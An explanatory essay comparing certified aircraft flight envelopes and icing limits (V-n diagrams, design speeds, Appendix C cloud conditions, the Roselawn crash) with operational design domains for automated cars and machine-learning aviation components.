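# Certified flight envelopes and icing limits as precedents for operational design domains

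## What a certified envelope and an operational design domain are

A flight envelope is the set of speeds, load factors and altitudes within which a regulator approves an aircraft to fly. (The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight; it is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank.) An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which engineers designed an automated system to work. For a self-driving car, that may mean certain motorways, in daylight, below a certain speed. The flight envelope is a much older idea and is legally binding, whereas the term ODD entered the car industry's main vocabulary of automation only in 2016. In both cases the makers vouch for safety only within particular conditions, so safety depends on how well they chose those conditions and on who or what keeps the machine within them.

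### Type certification and the flight manual

Before an airline can put a new type of aircraft into service, a regulator has to find that the design meets the airworthiness rules, which is called type certification. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules for airliners and other transport aeroplanes are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Because type certification applies to the design, every aircraft built to that design starts out with the same limits.

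The aeroplane flight manual lists those limits, called operating limitations. The manufacturer writes the manual and the regulator approves it. According to the FAA's handbook for pilots, the manual contains the procedures and limitations for a particular make and model, and usually for a single aircraft identified by serial number. Manufacturers also publish general information manuals, but these are not FAA-approved or kept current, and pilots may not use them in place of the approved manual. Some limits also appear in the cockpit, as coloured markings on the instruments or as placards.

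Obeying these limits is a legal duty. *§ 91.9 Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), prohibits operating a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual, markings and placards, or with those prescribed by the authority of the country of registry. The same section contains one exception. A pilot who exceeds the manual's maximum speed has therefore broken the law even if the flight ends well.

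Some approvals, such as the one for flight in icing, are optional. A manufacturer that seeks icing approval must show that the aeroplane can operate safely throughout an icing envelope, which is a set of cloud conditions that the regulator defines by water content, drop size, temperature and extent. For transport aeroplanes this envelope is Appendix C to Part 25, which leaves out freezing drizzle and freezing rain. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 approved for Appendix C icing, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994 after holding in freezing drizzle, killing all 68 people on board.

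### Learned systems and the data behind them

Engineers have traditionally written an aircraft's software from explicit requirements, such as sounding a particular warning when the speed falls below a set value. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes machine learning as a shift from functions that people specify and program to functions that statistical algorithms infer from data. A reviewer can see where a written rule stops applying by reading it, but can't find a learned system's limits by reading its thousands or millions of fitted numbers. Its developers can instead point to the data, but they have good grounds for trusting the system only where it had enough data to learn from.

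In a small example from the same paper, an aircraft uses a learned component only during take-off. The designers specify speeds from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the local speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They then find they have too few records of take-offs from airfields below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to sea level and higher, while the component keeps the wider range.

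No future take-off will exactly match the training records, but a sound model should handle one whose speed and altitude are surrounded by many recorded examples. Heavy cargo aircraft, however, often pass Mach 0.4 while taking off, and the model has no examples from that region. An input like this, which is unlike the data developers used to build the system, is *out of distribution*. The model will usually still return an answer, which may look as plausible as any other.

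*Distribution shift* is a change in the whole stream of inputs, so that the mix in service no longer matches the development data. Suppose an airline that has used the take-off component on passenger aircraft now installs it on freighters, whose take-offs are heavier and faster on average. Some of these take-offs are out of distribution, but the component could perform worse even if none were. If take-offs cluster near Mach 0.38, where training records were sparse, an error that used to occur once a year may occur every week, even though every speed and altitude is still within its permitted range. A list of upper and lower limits alone would not capture this kind of shift. Kaakai and colleagues describe a domain by its parameters, the admissible values of each and, where it matters, how often those values occur.

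If the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft such as the freighter, the airline has misused the component. But they may have meant to include them and left a requirement out of the specification, which they discover only once the aircraft are flying. In Kaakai and colleagues' account of this second case, the range in real operation extends to about Mach 0.5, while the specified range still ends at 0.4. As well as changing the figure, the designers would need take-off records up to the new limit and a new demonstration that the model behaves correctly there.

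### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from the car industry. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, publishes J3016, a document that sorts driving automation into six levels, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car drives itself wherever a person could). The first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), used the phrase "driving mode" for a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The revision of September 2016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), introduced "operational design domain" as the preferred term for many of the old uses. The new term was wider because it also covered conditions that a system may depend on but that aren't types of driving, such as fog,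 nightfall or the edge of a city.

BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the June 2018 definition of the domain as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". A note adds that these can include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The 2016 edition gives the example of a system designed to drive only on one military base, only below 25 mph, or only in daylight. The words "or feature thereof" matter because one car may have several features, such as one for motorway queues and one for parking, each with its own domain.

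The current edition of SAE International's J3016, dated 20 September 2026, replaces the April 2021 edition. Its short descriptions of levels 3 and 4 both refer to automated driving "under defined conditions". At level 3 a person must take over after an alert or an evident fault in the vehicle, while at level 4 the car can deal with the risk without a person taking over.

The definition applies to both ordinary programmed systems and learned ones. For a learned system, developers also use the domain to decide which data to collect. Kaakai and colleagues regard this use as new for aviation, where engineers have long written down the conditions a product must handle. They wrote their paper as groundwork for guidance that SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, were drafting together.

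"Designed to function" describes only what a car's makers intended. J3016 sets no test that the car must pass before they can use the phrase, and SAE International says the current edition is a taxonomy, not a safety standard. An approved flight envelope rests on a regulator's finding, whereas an ODD does so only if some other rule requires it.

Such rules exist for cars in some places. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes the level 3 systems that BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany. Until the permitted speeds recently rose, the systems worked only on approved German motorways, in good weather, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later reached 95 km/h. The United Nations regulation for such systems now allows up to 130 km/h in countries that have adopted it into national law, including Germany, so the manufacturers' own domains were narrower than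 the regulation's limit. S&P Global, a consultancy that focuses on the market rather than safety, attributes this caution to liability, which passes to the manufacturer while a level 3 system is driving.

### Three promises

A flight manual and a well-made ODD have the same structure. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, describes this structure for road vehicles. Developers have to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For both aircraft and road vehicles, the makers and operators promise that they have tested the machine for a stated set of conditions, that someone or something will keep it within those conditions, and that there is a workable response if it leaves them. Each of these promises can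 fail while the other two hold.

Testing alone is not enough when the machine gets into trouble inside its domain. A motorway driving system might have a domain of dry weather and speeds below 60 km/h. On a dry afternoon, at 50 km/h, it could meet low winter sun that its developers never included in their tests and fail to detect a stationary lorry. No alert would sound, because every condition of the domain was satisfied, and the person in the driver's seat would have no reason to take over. Under the York guidance, developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first chose may need to add restrictions.

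Keeping the machine inside the set is a separate job. In an aircraft, the pilot does it, under the legal duty in § 91.9. A level 4 car with no driver has to be engineered to do it. SAE International notes that such a vehicle by design does not operate outside its domain, except when a person drives it temporarily, for example to manage a brief departure from the domain. Suppose the motorway system is excellent in dry weather and can pull over safely when it has to, but its sensors do not register light rain. When rain starts, the car drives on because it cannot detect that it has left its domain. Proper testing in dry weather and a good pull-over response do not prevent this.

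A system's response to leaving its operational design domain depends on its level of automation. At level 3, the system prompts the person in the car to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4, it must be able to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition by itself, which may mean stopping in its lane or moving out of traffic first. J3016 treats driving and this fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can perform one cannot necessarily perform the other. For example, the motorway system might drive well in the dry and detect the first drops of rain, but issue its takeover request to a person who has fallen asleep.

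Evidence for one promise is thus poor evidence for the others. A million kilometres of faultless driving in dry weather gives no reason to believe that the car would detect rain or that its passenger would wake. The three promises are not equally independent, however, because the response depends on detection. It can fail even after the system correctly detects that it is leaving its domain, but it never starts if nothing detects the departure.

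Narrowing the domain, the remedy in the York guidance, leaves fewer conditions to test but makes departures from the domain more frequent. A car whose system works only below 60 km/h and in good weather reaches a limit every time the traffic speeds up or the weather worsens. S&P Global reports that the German level 3 systems deactivated regularly and that customers, who had paid €6,000 to €7,000, found them disappointing. By April 2026 BMW was withdrawing its system from the 7 Series. Each deactivation was also a handover, which required the system to detect the limit in time and a person to be ready to drive.

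## How certification bounds speed, load and altitude

To set the limits of a new airliner, engineers start from the V-n diagram, a graph with airspeed (V) along the bottom and load factor (n) up the side. Under § 25.333 of Part 25, in the current text on eCFR, the aeroplane must meet the strength rules at every combination of speed and load on and inside the diagram's boundary. Part of the boundary comes from aerodynamics, because a slow wing can't produce enough lift to overload itself. The rest comes from figures that the regulator prescribes or that the manufacturer chooses under the regulator's rules.

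### Drawing the diagram

The left-hand edge is the stall boundary. Lift increases with the square of the airspeed. It also increases with the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) up to a critical angle, beyond which the airflow separates and the wing stalls. The most lift a wing can produce at speed V is therefore ½ρV²S × C, where ρ is the density of the air, S is the wing area and C is the wing's maximum lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift its shape can produce.

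At load factor n, lift equals n times the weight W. At the point of stalling, then, nW = ½ρV²S × C. In straight and level flight n is 1 and the speed at that point is the ordinary stall speed, Vs, so W = ½ρVs²S × C. Dividing the first equation by the second leaves n = (V/Vs)², or

V = Vs × √n.

An aeroplane that stalls at 100 knots in straight and level flight, where the load is 1 g, stalls at 141 knots at 2 g, as in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. At 2.5 g it stalls at 158 knots. A pilot flying at 150 knots can therefore stall it by pulling back hard enough on the controls. Adding 10% to the aeroplane's weight raises every stall speed by about 5%.

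The top edge is the positive limit load factor, the greatest load factor the designers must plan for in a manoeuvre. Section 25.337 requires it to be at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, but it may never be below 2.5 and need not be above 3.8. The minimum is 2.9 for an aeroplane of 20,000 pounds and 2.5 for any aeroplane of 50,000 pounds or more. Section 25.345 sets a lower figure of 2.0 when the flaps are extended for take-off or landing.

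The bottom edge covers loads that push the wings downwards. It stays at −1 up to the design cruising speed, then rises in a straight line to zero at the design dive speed, which is the right-hand edge of the diagram.

In the example, the stall boundary meets the top edge at 158 knots, and the rules base the *design manoeuvring speed*, VA, on this crossing. A pilot who pulls back hard below 158 knots will stall the wing before reaching 2.5 g. At higher speeds the wing can exceed that limit, and at 200 knots it could reach 4 g before stalling.

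The manufacturer chooses the other design speeds within the rules in eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*. The *design cruising speed*, VC, must be far enough above VB, the design speed for the strongest gusts, that severe turbulence is unlikely to push the aeroplane past VC. VC must usually exceed VB by at least 1.32 times a reference gust speed, or about 44 knots at sea level, but it need not exceed the fastest speed the engines can sustain in level flight.

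The *design dive speed*, VD, must be higher still. A manufacturer can keep VC to no more than 0.8 of VD, so that a VC of 240 knots requires a VD of at least 300. Alternatively, it can calculate how much speed the aeroplane would gain in an upset. The aeroplane starts in steady flight at VC, descends for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees steeper, and then pulls up at 1.5 g. If drag did not rise with speed, gravity would add about 50 knots in that time. A manufacturer using this option must also calculate the margin needed for gusts, instrument errors and small differences between airframes, and use the larger of the two margins.

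Finally, the *maximum operating speed*, VMO, is the limit that airline pilots see. Section 25.1505 of the Code of Federal Regulations puts it no higher than VC, and far enough below the dive speed to make it "highly improbable" that a crew will exceed the dive speed by accident. The European rule, in EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* (2003), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, is almost word for word the same. For the invented aeroplane, the speeds might be:

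| Speed | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stall speed at 1 g | 100 knots | Flight test, § 25.103 |
| Design manoeuvring speed, VA | 158 knots | Vs × √2.5, § 25.335(c) |
| Maximum operating speed, VMO | 240 knots | No higher than VC, § 25.1505 |
| Design cruising speed, VC | 240 knots | Manufacturer's choice under § 25.335(a) |
| Design dive speed, VD | 300 knots | VC ÷ 0.8, § 25.335(b) |

### What changes with altitude

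Each diagram applies to only one weight and one altitude. Under § 25.321, engineers must check the loads at each critical altitude in the manufacturer's selected range, and at weights from the lightest to the heaviest. They use equivalent airspeed, which corrects for thinner air, so a given speed produces roughly the same force on the wing at any altitude.

As an aeroplane approaches the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wing, which can shift the centre of lift and make the controls behave unpredictably. Equivalent airspeed doesn't account for these effects, which begin at a lower equivalent airspeed high up, where the air is cold and sound travels more slowly. The aeroplane therefore has a second limit, MMO, given as a Mach number, and the crew observe whichever limit they would reach first at their altitude. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that jets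 have a "maximum operating" limit instead of a "never exceed" one because Mach effects come on gradually. Exceeding the limit by a few hundredths of a Mach number makes the aeroplane somewhat less predictable, but not suddenly uncontrollable.

Close to an aeroplane's maximum altitude, the range of usable speeds narrows at both ends. The thin air leaves less spare lift at low speed, and Mach effects limit high speed. Flying too slowly or too fast produces buffeting, a shaking caused by disturbed airflow. For aeroplanes that fly above 25,000 feet, or whose design dive speed exceeds Mach 0.6, § 25.251 requires the manufacturer to find the load factor at which buffeting starts for each combination of speed, weight and altitude. If buffeting started at 1.3 g, a level turn at 40 degrees of bank would set it off. Under the rule, the buffet boundary must leave enough room for normal flying, and probable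 accidental excursions past it must not become unsafe.

### What the margins protect against

The rules distinguish limit load, the greatest load expected in service, from ultimate load, which is normally 1.5 times as great (§§ 25.301 and 25.303). For the example aeroplane, limit load corresponds to a 2.5 g manoeuvre and ultimate load to 3.75 g. Under § 25.305, the structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation. In a static test, it must also hold ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, though it may deform permanently. The factor of 1.5 allows for loads worse than predicted or parts slightly weaker than calculated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1531 Maneuvering flight load factors* does not allow the load factor limits for service to exceed the positive limit load factors, so this margin is not spare capacity for pilots.

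An aeroplane can still be overloaded despite a 50% margin. At 200 knots the example wing can produce 4 g, which exceeds even the ultimate load, so safety at that speed still depends on the pilot not pulling too hard, or on a device that prevents this.

Gusts need separate treatment because they load the wing whatever the pilot does. A rising column of air suddenly increases the angle of attack and therefore lift. Section 25.341 prescribes a reference gust of 56 feet per second at sea level, falling to 44 at 15,000 feet, for speeds between VB and VC. At the dive speed, the required gust is half as strong. Engineers must consider gusts that build up over distances from 30 to 350 feet, because the distance that strains the wing most may differ from the one that strains the tail most. The limits therefore include an assumption about the weather that pilots never have to check by measuring gusts.

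The gap between maximum operating speed and dive speed protects against accidental overspeed. Under § 25.253, test crews simulate events that might cause it, including gusts, a knock to the controls, passengers moving about the cabin, and levelling off after a climb. They must then show that a pilot who takes a normal time to react to the speed warning can recover without unusual strength or skill. Flight tests extend to the *demonstrated dive speed*, VDF. At all speeds up to VDF, the aeroplane must be free of excessive vibration and the controls must not reverse their effect.

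The design must also have a margin against flutter, a vibration in which the moving air feeds energy into the bending of a wing or tail until the structure may break. Under § 25.629 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the aeroplane must be free of this kind of instability at speeds up to 15% above the dive speed, which is 345 knots for the example aeroplane. Engineers can show this without flying that fast, by using analysis, wind-tunnel tests and shaking the aeroplane on the ground, supported by flight tests up to VDF.

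At the slow end, the margin covers time as well as speed. Under § 25.207, when the aeroplane slows by no more than one knot per second, stall warning must start at least 5 knots or 5%, whichever is greater, above the speed at which the aeroplane stalls. In the example aeroplane, the warning would therefore start at 105 knots or more, at least five seconds before the stall. A sharper manoeuvre leaves less time, so test pilots also fly turns at 1.5 g or more while losing at least 2 knots per second. The warning must come early enough that a pilot who waits one second before starting to recover can still prevent the stall.

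### From a printed limit to a refused command

The weakest form of enforcement is a written limit. *§ 25.1583 Operating limitations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the flight manual to give the maximum operating speed and state that crews may not deliberately exceed it in climb, cruise or descent, except in authorised flight tests or pilot training. A manual or placard works only if the crew know the limit and notice that they are approaching it.

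The aeroplane's natural behaviour gives the pilot some warning. When a pilot has trimmed it to hold a certain speed, § 25.173 requires a steady pull on the controls to fly slower and a push to fly faster, with the force increasing on average by at least 1 pound for every 6 knots. A pilot who lets the speed drift 30 knots from the trimmed speed should therefore feel at least 5 pounds of resistance. Section 25.207 accepts buffeting as the stall warning if it is clear enough, but doesn't accept a warning light alone, because the pilot might not be looking at it.

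Many airliners have a *stick shaker*, a motor that rattles the control column as the wing approaches the stall. A wing stalls at a critical angle of attack, not at a fixed speed, so the measured angle usually triggers the shaker. The same trigger angle can work at 100 knots in level flight and at 158 knots in a 2.5 g pull-up, without anyone calculating the new stall speed. But that angle is set for a wing in a known condition. Ice can make the airflow separate at a smaller angle, which is why the thresholds on the ATR 72 mattered at Roselawn.

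A shaker only warns the pilot, but a *stick pusher* moves the column forward at a chosen angle of attack, dropping the nose abruptly whether or not the pilot has responded to the warning. Manufacturers may fit one where the natural stall would be dangerous or hard to recognise. Its activation then marks the limit of usable flight, and § 25.103 requires the official stall speed to be at least 2 knots or 2% above the speed at which the pusher acts, whichever is greater. A pilot can usually overpower a pusher by pulling harder.

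Fly-by-wire protection goes further because it does not need a mechanical link that the pilot could pull against. Moving the stick sends a command to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. If the command would take the aeroplane past a protected angle of attack, load factor or speed, the computer carries it out only up to the limit, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling.

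The standard rules were not written for such functions. When Bombardier sought approval for the BD-500, an airliner that has one for angle of attack, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) classed the function as a "novel or unusual design feature" and set extra requirements for it.

Test pilots are supposed to show that an aeroplane behaves well up to VDF, but overspeed protection may prevent it from flying that fast. The FAA's *Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD Recommendation Report* (2020), written by an advisory group of manufacturers, regulators and a pilots' union, records the disagreement over what to do about this.

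The manufacturers wanted only a limited check beyond the protected speed. They argued that only a rare, severe gust would push the aeroplane past that speed, that the automatic protection would bring it back within seconds, and that repeated high-speed dives endanger test crews. They added that engineers would learn little about how the aeroplane normally handles from tests with altered software. The FAA's specialist replied that such a gust may still occur, and that it is better to take the risk in a controlled test than to discover a handling problem in service.

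I read the compromise as favoring the specialist, because the group agreed that each relevant handling quality needed to be assessed at the higher speeds.

Manufacturers would be able to switch off or modify the protection for those tests. The group also recommended adding a steeper upset to § 25.335 for protected aeroplanes, in which the flight path drops by 15 degrees. The FAA was already imposing this upset through special conditions, but as of July 2026, § 25.335 still doesn't include it.

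Protection can also reduce the structural strength the rules require. Under § 25.337(d), designers may use lower manoeuvring load factors if the aeroplane's features make it impossible to exceed them in flight. Similarly, the margin between cruising and dive speeds at high altitude is normally at least Mach 0.07, but an analysis that includes the effects of automatic systems can reduce it to 0.05, in which case the structure relies partly on those systems.

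The rules therefore also cover computer failures. Section 25.302, added in 2024, sets the required safety factor according to how likely a failure is and how long the aeroplane is likely to fly with it. If a failure occurs more than once in a thousand flight hours, the full factor of 1.5 applies to the rest of the flight. The aeroplane must indicate to the crew any failure that leaves a factor below 1.25. Protection also depends on its sensors. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the computers withdrew stall protection after the airspeed readings became unreliable.

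### Why these limits are workable

Speed, load factor and altitude all describe the aeroplane's own state. A crew flying at 230 knots with a limit of 240 can see that they have 10 knots left, and they can slow down without knowing why the speed rose. The main outside influence in the diagram is the gust, and designers build in the strength to withstand it instead of asking pilots to judge the air ahead.

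Instruments show speed, Mach number and altitude continuously. Many airliners have no dial for load factor or angle of attack, but the pilot can infer load factor from bank angle in a level turn, and sensors supply the angle of attack to the stick shaker and stick pusher. These quantities usually change smoothly enough for a warning to come before the limit. Weight is harder to monitor because the crew generally calculate it from the loading figures and the fuel burned. An error in that calculation means the stall boundary is not where the crew expect it, and the airspeed indicator does not show the difference.

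Test pilots also deliberately fly outside the operating limits. Under § 25.201 they stall the aeroplane in straight flight and in turns banked at 30 degrees, with and without power, and with its centre of gravity in the worst position for recovery. In a wings-level stall, the aeroplane may not roll more than about 20 degrees before they have recovered. At high speed, they fly beyond the operating limit to VDF. An airline crew who drift to 250 knots in the example aeroplane have exceeded its operating limit, but test pilots have already checked that the controls work at that speed and that the aeroplane can slow down safely from it.

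## How the icing envelope was drawn and how aircraft are tested against it

An icing limit concerns the cloud ahead of the aeroplane, unlike a limit on speed or altitude. An aeroplane picks up ice in flight when it hits supercooled water, which has stayed liquid below 0 °C and freezes on contact. Before regulators could write limits for such clouds, researchers had to fly into them and measure how much water they held and how large the drops were.

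### The cloud flights of the 1940s

The flights came from earlier work on heated wings. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, had built heating systems for several aircraft, including the B-17 bomber and the C-46 transport. They had sized each system to produce a rise in surface temperature that had been enough before. To design for higher speeds and other wing shapes, they needed to know the properties of the clouds.

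Lewis (1947), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, reported the results of flights made in the winter of 1945–46 in *A Flight Investigation of the Meteorological Conditions*. Carl M. Christenson, a United Air Lines captain, flew a C-46 through icing, mainly along airline routes between San Francisco, Portland and Denver. The crew exposed small rotating cylinders to the airstream and worked out the water content of the cloud from the ice that built up on them. Most readings came from a pair of cylinders, 1/8 inch and 1 inch in diameter. Small drops tend to follow the air around a thick cylinder but strike a thin one, so comparing the ice on the two gave an average drop size.

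The season produced 232 of these observations. The largest average drop diameter was 50 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), in a cloud with only 0.15 grams of liquid water per cubic metre of air. Severe ice formed on the C-46's windshield, which was flush with the nose. According to Lewis, this windshield iced up only when large drops were present.

The next two winters added less data than one might expect. icinganalysis' *NACA-TN-1793*, on an engineer's website that reviews NACA's icing papers, gives a total of 93 observations of water content from 31 flights. The cylinders also measured the spread of drop sizes within a cloud poorly. icinganalysis' *NACA-TN-1424* reports that researchers compared two methods in the winter of 1946–47 and got inconsistent results. They still trusted the average drop diameter, but they could not reliably count the unusually large drops.

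In 1949 NACA turned the measurements into design figures. *Recommended Values of Meteorological Factors to Be Considered in the Design* (Jones and Lewis, 1949) drew on the research flights, airline and manufacturer tests of the DC-6, and observations from a mountain-top station in New Hampshire. It listed the "most probable maximum" conditions that an aeroplane flying in all weathers would meet, as distinct from the worst that could occur in nature.

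They acknowledged that most of the flights had taken place in winter over the northern United States, and that they had calculated the values for supercooled water in the tops of large summer clouds because nobody had measured them. They asked for flights in Alaska and the Arctic, and eventually worldwide. Kline and Walker's *Meteorological Analysis of Icing Conditions Encountered in Low-Altitude Stratiform Clouds* (1951) soon reported several encounters more severe than any previously measured over the same area, although researchers had met similar conditions elsewhere in the country.

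According to icinganalysis' *Conclusions of the Meteorology of Icing Clouds Thread*, the estimated water content of the wettest layer cloud at freezing point fell from 3.0 grams per cubic metre in 1946 to 0.8 in 1949. The later figure went into the airworthiness rules in 1955 and is still there. More recent instruments have broadly confirmed it. Some readings fell outside the envelope, but not far enough for regulators to redraw it, so limits drawn from a few winters of flying remain in use for ordinary cloud.

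### What Appendix C contains

In Appendix C, *liquid water content* is the mass of liquid water in a cubic metre of cloud. The drop diameter is a *mean effective diameter*, which is close to the median by volume, so about half of the cloud's water is in larger drops. *Horizontal extent* is how far the cloud stretches along the flight path. The appendix also sets altitude ranges, which together run from sea level to 30,000 feet.

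The icing envelope covers two sets of conditions. *Continuous maximum* icing represents layer clouds, which hold moderate amounts of water over long distances, and engineers have traditionally used it for wings and tails. *Intermittent maximum* icing represents heaped, convective clouds, which are wetter but narrower, and engineers have used it mainly for engines. *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)* (Jeck, 2002) tabulates the limits. Some of them appear below, rounded, in grams of water per cubic metre. The continuous figures are averages over 17.4 nautical miles, and the intermittent figures are averages over 2.6.

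| Temperature | Continuous, 15 microns | Continuous, 25 microns | Continuous, 40 microns | Intermittent, 15 microns | Intermittent, 25 microns | Intermittent, 40 microns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 2.90 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| −10 °C | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| −20 °C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.93 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| −30 °C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

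The limit falls as the air gets colder and as the drops get larger. For a layer cloud at 0 °C, it is 0.80 grams with 15-micron drops but only a fifth of that with 40-micron drops, the largest in the continuous maximum conditions.

FAA's *Appendix C* (2022) gives a factor by which to multiply the limit for other distances. Very wet patches rarely last, so the average over a longer distance is lower. For 100 nautical miles of layer cloud the factor is 0.46, which lowers the limit at −10 °C and 15 microns from 0.59 to 0.27. Jeck calls the standard distances arbitrary. They were convenient because most of the early cylinder readings were averages over roughly 10 and 3 miles.

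Engineers leave out this reduction when they estimate how much ice would build up during a 45-minute hold. At 200 knots an aeroplane covers 150 nautical miles in that time, and the factor for that distance would be below 0.46. They instead use the full water content, assuming that the whole holding pattern lies inside the wettest 17.4-mile patch of cloud. This is deliberately severe about the amount of water, but it doesn't increase the size of the drops.

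Some other boundaries have no recorded justification. Appendix C starts at 15 microns, yet half of the average drop diameters in one early set of measurements were below 13. Jeck found no statement in the original papers that smaller drops could be ignored. He suggests that designers thought them unimportant for large, thick wings, although propellers and helicopter blades are more sensitive to them.

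### Why freezing drizzle and rain are missing

In 1949, Jones and Lewis gave freezing rain its own class, alongside three classes of cloud. They specified drops 1 millimetre across and an extent of 100 miles, but they had no measurements of freezing rain. On the only flight where anyone had tried to take them, the rain contained too little water for the instruments to distinguish it from the cloud it was falling through. So they assumed a rainfall of 0.1 inches per hour and calculated a water content of 0.15 grams per cubic metre.

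They also expected freezing rain to matter only for parts that a design based on the cloud conditions would leave unprotected, such as the small openings in the fuselage that sense air pressure for the airspeed indicator. When regulators turned the 1949 list into a rule, they dropped the freezing rain class. icinganalysis infers that the regulators thought equipment designed for the cloud classes would probably cope with freezing rain too, but it doesn't cite a document that makes this argument.

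Jones and Lewis gave freezing drizzle no class at all. Its drops measure 100 to 500 microns, between those of the cloud classes and the 1-millimetre raindrops. The FAA says freezing drizzle and freezing rain were both omitted because very little was known about supercooled large drops at the time. That is a fair description of the data, but Lewis had seen hints of them in the iced windshield, and in another 1947 paper he advised designers to consider drops larger than 35 microns.

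The icing envelope left out freezing drizzle and freezing rain, but the operating rules didn't specifically prohibit flight in them, as the FAA acknowledged in *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements* (2010), a proposal to change the rules. An aeroplane approved for icing could therefore fly legally into freezing drizzle, even though its manufacturer had never had to test it in those conditions. The maximum operating speed in the previous section is different because the same figure limits both what is approved and how fast the pilot may fly.

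### How drop size decides where ice forms

Air divides in front of a wing and flows around it. A water drop is much denser than air and turns less sharply, so it may hit the wing. The smallest drops nearly follow the air, and any that hit the wing do so near its leading edge. Larger drops follow straighter paths and can hit further back.

Engineers describe this with an *inertia parameter*:

K = ρd²V / (18μL)

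Here ρ is the density of water, d the diameter of the drop, V the airspeed, μ the viscosity of air, and L a length representing the obstacle's size, such as the radius of the wing's leading edge. The higher K is, the less the drop turns with the air.

The inertia parameter grows with the square of a drop's diameter because the drop's mass grows with the cube of the diameter, while the drag on a tiny, slow-moving drop grows only in proportion to the diameter. A 200-micron drop is five times as wide as a 40-micron drop, so its inertia parameter is 25 times as large at the same speed and on the same wing.

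Without L, the formula gives the distance a drop would coast if fired into still air at speed V. At 175 knots and just below freezing, this is about half a metre for a 40-micron drop and 12 metres for a 200-micron drop. Both figures are too high because the drag on a fast-moving drop rises faster with speed than the formula assumes. Using a standard drag curve for spheres and the air density at around 10,000 feet shortens the distances to about 13 centimetres and 1.5 metres. The larger drop then coasts about 11 times as far as the smaller one, instead of 25 times.

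The formula also treats each drop as a rigid sphere that stays where it lands. Large drops can flatten or break up as they approach the wing, and they may splash when they hit it, so some of the water leaves the surface or lands again further back. K is therefore a better guide to which drops will strike far back than to how much ice they will leave there.

Lewis's crew had used the same effect to measure the largest drops in a cloud. They wrapped a fixed 4-inch cylinder in blueprint paper, exposed it briefly, and measured the width of the band the drops had marked. Larger drops left a band that extended further round the cylinder.

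On a wing, the width of that band determines how much surface needs protection. Many propeller aircraft use de-icing boots, rubber strips on the front of the wing that inflate to crack off ice. According to the FAA, designers typically decide how far back the protection reaches by calculating where 40-micron drops land. If larger drops freeze behind the boot, inflating it won't remove the ice, as happened on Flight 4184 in 1994.

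Jeck describes the 40-micron figure as an arbitrary convention and points out that it refers to a single drop, not to the median of a cloud. Even inside Appendix C, a cloud with a median diameter of 40 microns has half of its water in larger drops, and some of them can land beyond the calculated limit. The boot's edge therefore never marked the furthest point a drop could reach. The amount of ice is small, though, because the allowed water content at that median diameter is low, at 0.16 grams per cubic metre or less in layer cloud.

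The envelope's history may have made this easier to overlook. NACA's researchers were mostly designing heated wings, so their main question was how much heat the water would absorb. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009), an industry safety group, considers Appendix C well suited to *anti-icing* systems, which stop ice from forming, but not sufficient to prevent every hazard to *de-icing* systems, which remove ice after it has formed. An aeroplane with boots always carries some ice between inflations, so its safety depends more on where that ice is.

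### Showing that an aeroplane complies

Engineers seeking icing approval begin with analysis because no one could fly every combination of water content, drop size, temperature and distance in the continuous and intermittent maximum conditions. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 125*, which contains the ice-protection rule for another class of operators, sets out the general pattern of analyzing whether each component's protection is adequate and then running tests.

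Engineers look for the *critical case*, the allowed condition that does the most harm. icinganalysis' *Using Appendix C for Ice Shape Analysis* gives a typical set of twelve points for layer cloud, combining drop sizes of 15, 25 and 40 microns with four temperatures from 0 °C to −30 °C. Engineers calculate the shape of the ice that would form at each point, then repeat the calculations for the altitudes and speeds at which the aeroplane flies.

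The worst icing condition depends on temperature and the part of the aeroplane, as well as on how much water the cloud holds. Clouds can hold the most water near 0 °C, but at that temperature some of it may flow back along the wing instead of freezing where it lands. Colder drops freeze at once, but colder clouds hold less water. The critical condition also differs between parts of the aeroplane because a thin tail catches small drops more efficiently than a thick wing. As a shortcut, engineers may assume that the thickest ice is the most harmful, which is reasonable for ice on the leading edge but is little help in assessing a thin ridge further back.

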